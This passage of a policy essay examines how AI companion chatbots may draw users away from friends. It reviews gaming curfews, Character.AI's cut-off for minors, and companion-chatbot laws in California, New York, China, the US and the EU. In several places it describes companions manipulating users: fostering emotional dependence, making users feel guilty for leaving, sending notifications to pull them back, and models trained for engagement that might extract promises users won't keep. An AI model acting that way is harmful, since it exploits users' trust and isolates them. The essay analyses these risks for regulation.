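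In 2021 China tightened its limit on minors' gaming to three hours a week, confined to set evening hours on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, then reported that minors' share of playing time on its Chinese games had fallen from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. But Tencent had an interest in reporting a large drop, and a child playing on a grandparent's account would count as an adult.

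More recent research suggests that a limit could have benefits if people followed it. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (2024), Barwick, Chen and colleagues linked Chinese university students' phone records to their grades and first jobs. They estimate that extending the three-hour limit to students would raise their starting wages by 0.7%. The estimate comes from a model that assumes students comply, and it concerns study and work, not friendship.

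South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. in 2011. Choi and colleagues (2018) found that the ban had no lasting effect of practical importance on teenagers' internet use or sleep. By then many children were playing on phones, which the ban largely did not cover. South Korea ended the ban at the start of 2022 and kept a system that lets parents and children request their own limits.

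Limits that people set for themselves have better evidence behind them, having reduced phone use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Companion apps could offer adults the same tool, with a delay before they can raise a limit, so that a limit set in the morning still applies that night.

### Pointing users toward other people

A companion could also encourage people to see their friends. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with a section on respecting real-world ties. Under that section, the models should avoid language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

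No published trial seems to have tested whether such encouragement leads to more meetings. A specific prompt seems more promising than generic advice to call a friend, which may do little and could be painful for someone who has nobody to call. If a user mentions that her sister is in town, the companion could help her suggest a time for lunch and then end the conversation. The experiment on rehearsing difficult conversations with an AI suggests that help with a particular step can work.

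This rule conflicts with engagement training, because a user who goes out to lunch stops chatting. A company that wanted to follow the rule and still train for engagement would have to reward the model for conversations that end with a plan to meet someone. The model might then learn to extract promises that users don't keep, so the company would also need to ask later whether the meeting took place.

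### Keeping minors out

After several lawsuits, Character.AI chose the strictest option for minors, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. It would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. K-12 Dive reported that the company noted questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This matters because most chatbot safety work concerns what chatbots write, but even polite conversations could lead to withdrawal.

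A ban depends on knowing who is a child. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned while the ban was being prepared that Character.AI users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. The company planned to estimate ages with its own tool and an outside service, and to fall back on facial recognition or government ID, according to TechBriefly (2025).

No published study seems to have tracked what teenagers did after Character.AI removed their access. They might have seen more of their friends, or moved to a general chatbot or an app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI could have learned a lot by removing access in some regions a month earlier than in others and surveying teenagers in both groups of regions.

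### What the laws cover

The table shows the main laws and proposals in December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who is protected | Main requirements | Does it address withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Self-harm protocol; AI disclosure; break reminders for minors every three hours | Barely |
| California SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Under-18s | Time limits; no encouraging emotional reliance; risk assessments and audits | Partly, for minors |
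| New York Article 47 (in force since November 2025) | All users | Self-harm protocol; notices that the companion isn't human | No |
| New York Article 48 (from January 2027) | Under-18s | Ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Partly, for minors |
| China's interim measures (in force since July 2026) | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | No aim of replacing social contact; two-hour reminders; easy exit | Yes |
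| GUARD Act (US bill) | Mainly under-18s | Ban on companions for minors; age checks; notices every 30 minutes | Only by excluding minors |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Consumers | Rules on addictive and manipulative design | Possibly |

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how much contact users have with other people. It excludes game characters that can discuss only the game, so an AI teammate of this kind could replace a player's friends without being covered by the law.

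Lawmakers had tried to go further that year with AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it targeted "addictive engagement" among other things. Newsom signed SB 1119 the following September, with OpenAI's support, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

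SB 1119 is the American law closest to addressing withdrawal. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, telling a child to return often, or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. But the harms they must assess are physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy-related or discriminatory, so a companion that made a teenager content to stop seeing friends might not count as harmful. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, also need no audit until 2032.

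The new law also deletes SB 243's duties toward minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. In the six months between, neither law seems to require break reminders for children.

New York's Article 47 applies only to systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their feelings and sustain a personal dialogue. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research, even though many relationships with AI begin with ordinary use of such products. Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, closes much of that gap for minors. Its text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies. It bans flattery, simulated emotions, encouragement to self-isolate,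 and replies that put engagement ahead of safety guardrails. It sets no time limit, and a companion could still cause a child to withdraw without ever encouraging it.

China's measures apply to services that simulate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They prohibit providers from indulging users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships. They also prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers must give every user a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this requirement as applying to users who show signs of dependence.

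Proving that a companion damaged someone's relationships will be difficult. Large providers must submit safety assessments that cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, but not how much time they spend with other people. If regulators required a long holdout experiment that asked participants about in-person time, they could find out whether a product was causing the harm the measures forbid. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can also order a service to close.

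The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI a year later. The federal government may even weaken state laws. The law firm Nelson Mullins explains that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, partly on free-speech grounds.

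The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 to address addictive design. Lawmakers would then have to negotiate it, so binding rules are probably years away. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications broke the EU's existing law on online platforms. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but losing an evening a week with friends would probably not meet that threshold.

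### Objections

Most of the rules above would still let adults decide how to spend their evenings. A companion that lets people leave when they say goodbye, or enforces a limit they chose themselves, gives them more control. Adults could reasonably object to compulsory limits, which are much harder to justify while the evidence of harm is this thin. None of the American laws imposes such limits on users known to be adults.

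The arguments for and against limiting a chatbot's memory are more evenly balanced for teenagers. New York will prohibit chatbots from using anything a minor told them about personal matters or health in an earlier session, even if a parent consents. A chatbot could then fail to detect that a 17-year-old had sounded more hopeless each night that week. But memory also helps a companion get users attached to it and identify which ones are easy to influence. California's approach seems better to me because it turns memory off by default and lets a parent turn it on.

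Age checks also affect adults' privacy, since a company can't identify children without checking everyone. People tell companions things they would tell nobody else, and a leak linking those conversations to a passport could do lasting damage. To limit the risk, New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately and to offer at least one method that either avoids government ID or preserves anonymity. California relies first on an age bracket from the device or app store, which reveals less but is easier to get around on a shared device. Companies there can also skip the check by applying most of the protections to all users. That would protect privacy, but adults would face restrictions meant for children, including a two-hour limit they couldn't lift without proving their age.

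Isolated users have the most to lose from strict limits, because if a companion is their only regular company, they may just spend more time alone. When Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, many users grieved as if they had lost a partner, which suggests that even changing a companion can be painful. The Chinese measures address some of this by encouraging companionship services for older people and requiring notice before a service closes, but they define vulnerability mainly by age. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes this and proposes taking mental condition into account. That would help a lonely 40-year-old, but it would also require companies to infer more about users' private lives.

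A less intrusive way to protect isolated adults is to regulate how companions behave rather than restrict access to them. Users could still talk to a companion, but it could not make them feel guilty for leaving or send a notification an hour later to draw them back. Befriending schemes, clubs and public places are better suited than a chatbot regulator to helping those who also lack people to see.
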